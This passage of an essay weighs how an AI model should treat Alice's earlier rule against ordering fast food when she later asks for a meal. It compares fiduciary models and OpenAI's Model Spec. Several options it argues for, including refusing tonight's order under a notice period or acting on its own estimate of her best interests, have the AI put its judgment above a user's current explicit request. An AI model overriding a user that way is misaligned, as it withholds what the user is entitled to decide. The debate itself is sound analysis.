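| Latest instruction wins | It orders the food | Her rule has no effect |
| Ask | It reminds her of the rule and asks what she wants | The tempted self answers |
| Delay the order | It orders in twenty minutes unless she cancels | She may still be hungry in twenty minutes |
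| Notice period | It refuses tonight, but she can end the rule from tomorrow | It is wrong tonight if she has really changed her mind |
| Best interests | It does what it judges best for her | Somebody has to define her interests |

An assistant can use a notice period to tell present bias from a change in circumstances. The present-biased Alice values fast food at 0.4 tonight but −1.4 tomorrow, so she wants tonight's meal but still wants the rule to apply tomorrow. If her health had improved and the meal would do only 4 units of harm, it would be worth 3.2 tonight and 1.4 tomorrow, so she would end the rule. Both versions of Alice would say yes if asked tonight whether to order, so that question can't distinguish them. However, a naive Alice might also end the rule, believing that she no longer needs it. The phone limits in the earlier experiment also took effect the next day.

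If the assistant refuses to order the food, Alice can still order it herself, so the refusal threatens her autonomy much less than an app that locks her out would. The refusal is more serious if the assistant controls her payments or she can't easily order without it.

Lawyers, doctors and trustees already make similar judgments as fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to act with loyalty and care toward those who rely on them. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes two legal models of loyalty. In the obedience model, a fiduciary follows instructions, while the best-interests model gives them more discretion. Some legal scholars prefer the second model for digital platforms because people can't understand complex systems well enough to give complete instructions. For example, an email provider might keep deleted messages for a short time in case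 the user deleted them by accident.

The obedience model doesn't determine which of Alice's two conflicting instructions to follow. The best-interests model requires an estimate of her interests, and Benthall and Shekman's checklist for designers includes the question of whether to discount future rewards and by how much. The answer could decide Alice's case, because the meal is worth 0.4 tonight if her beta of 0.7 is applied and −2 if it isn't.

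Fiduciary law is more useful for ruling out bad reasons. A trustee with several beneficiaries has a duty of impartiality. The trustee needn't treat them equally but mustn't let self-interest or favoritism affect the balance. If we extend this duty to one person's selves, the assistant must not side with hungry Alice just because its developer earns a commission on deliveries. Benthall and Shekman note that the law is unsettled on how fiduciary duties apply to AI.

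It seems best for the assistant to ask Alice, when she makes the rule, how she wants to be able to end it. She might choose a day's notice, with exceptions for holidays. This lets her decide in advance how firmly the rule binds her, while ensuring that she can always end it later. Because people accept commitments carelessly, the assistant should also check after a week or two that she still wants the rule.

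### What OpenAI's rules imply

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the early 2025 version, instructions from OpenAI outranked those from developers, which outranked those from users. Among instructions of equal rank, explicit ones took precedence over implicit ones, and then later ones over earlier ones. Alice gave both her instructions explicitly and as a user, so under those rules the assistant should order the fast food. Favoring later instructions works well for ordinary corrections, as when someone asks for a short summary and then wants a longer one. Alice's case is unusual because her first instruction was about how to treat later ones.

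OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. The revision updates the rules for resolving conflicts between instructions and, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), adds guidance on using memories and past conversations to understand what people want. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar", so a later instruction probably still overrides an earlier one when the two directly conflict.

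The guidance on memories gives an assistant grounds to remind Alice why she made her rule before it places the order. A reminder also fits the Spec's value of human agency, which includes helping people understand their choices and act for themselves. OpenAI's deployed models may behave differently. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company's caution that they "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

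If the assistant follows the latest instruction by default, Alice can't bind herself just by telling it to refuse her later requests, because she can take that instruction back in the same way. She would need a setting outside the conversation, where any change takes effect the next day.
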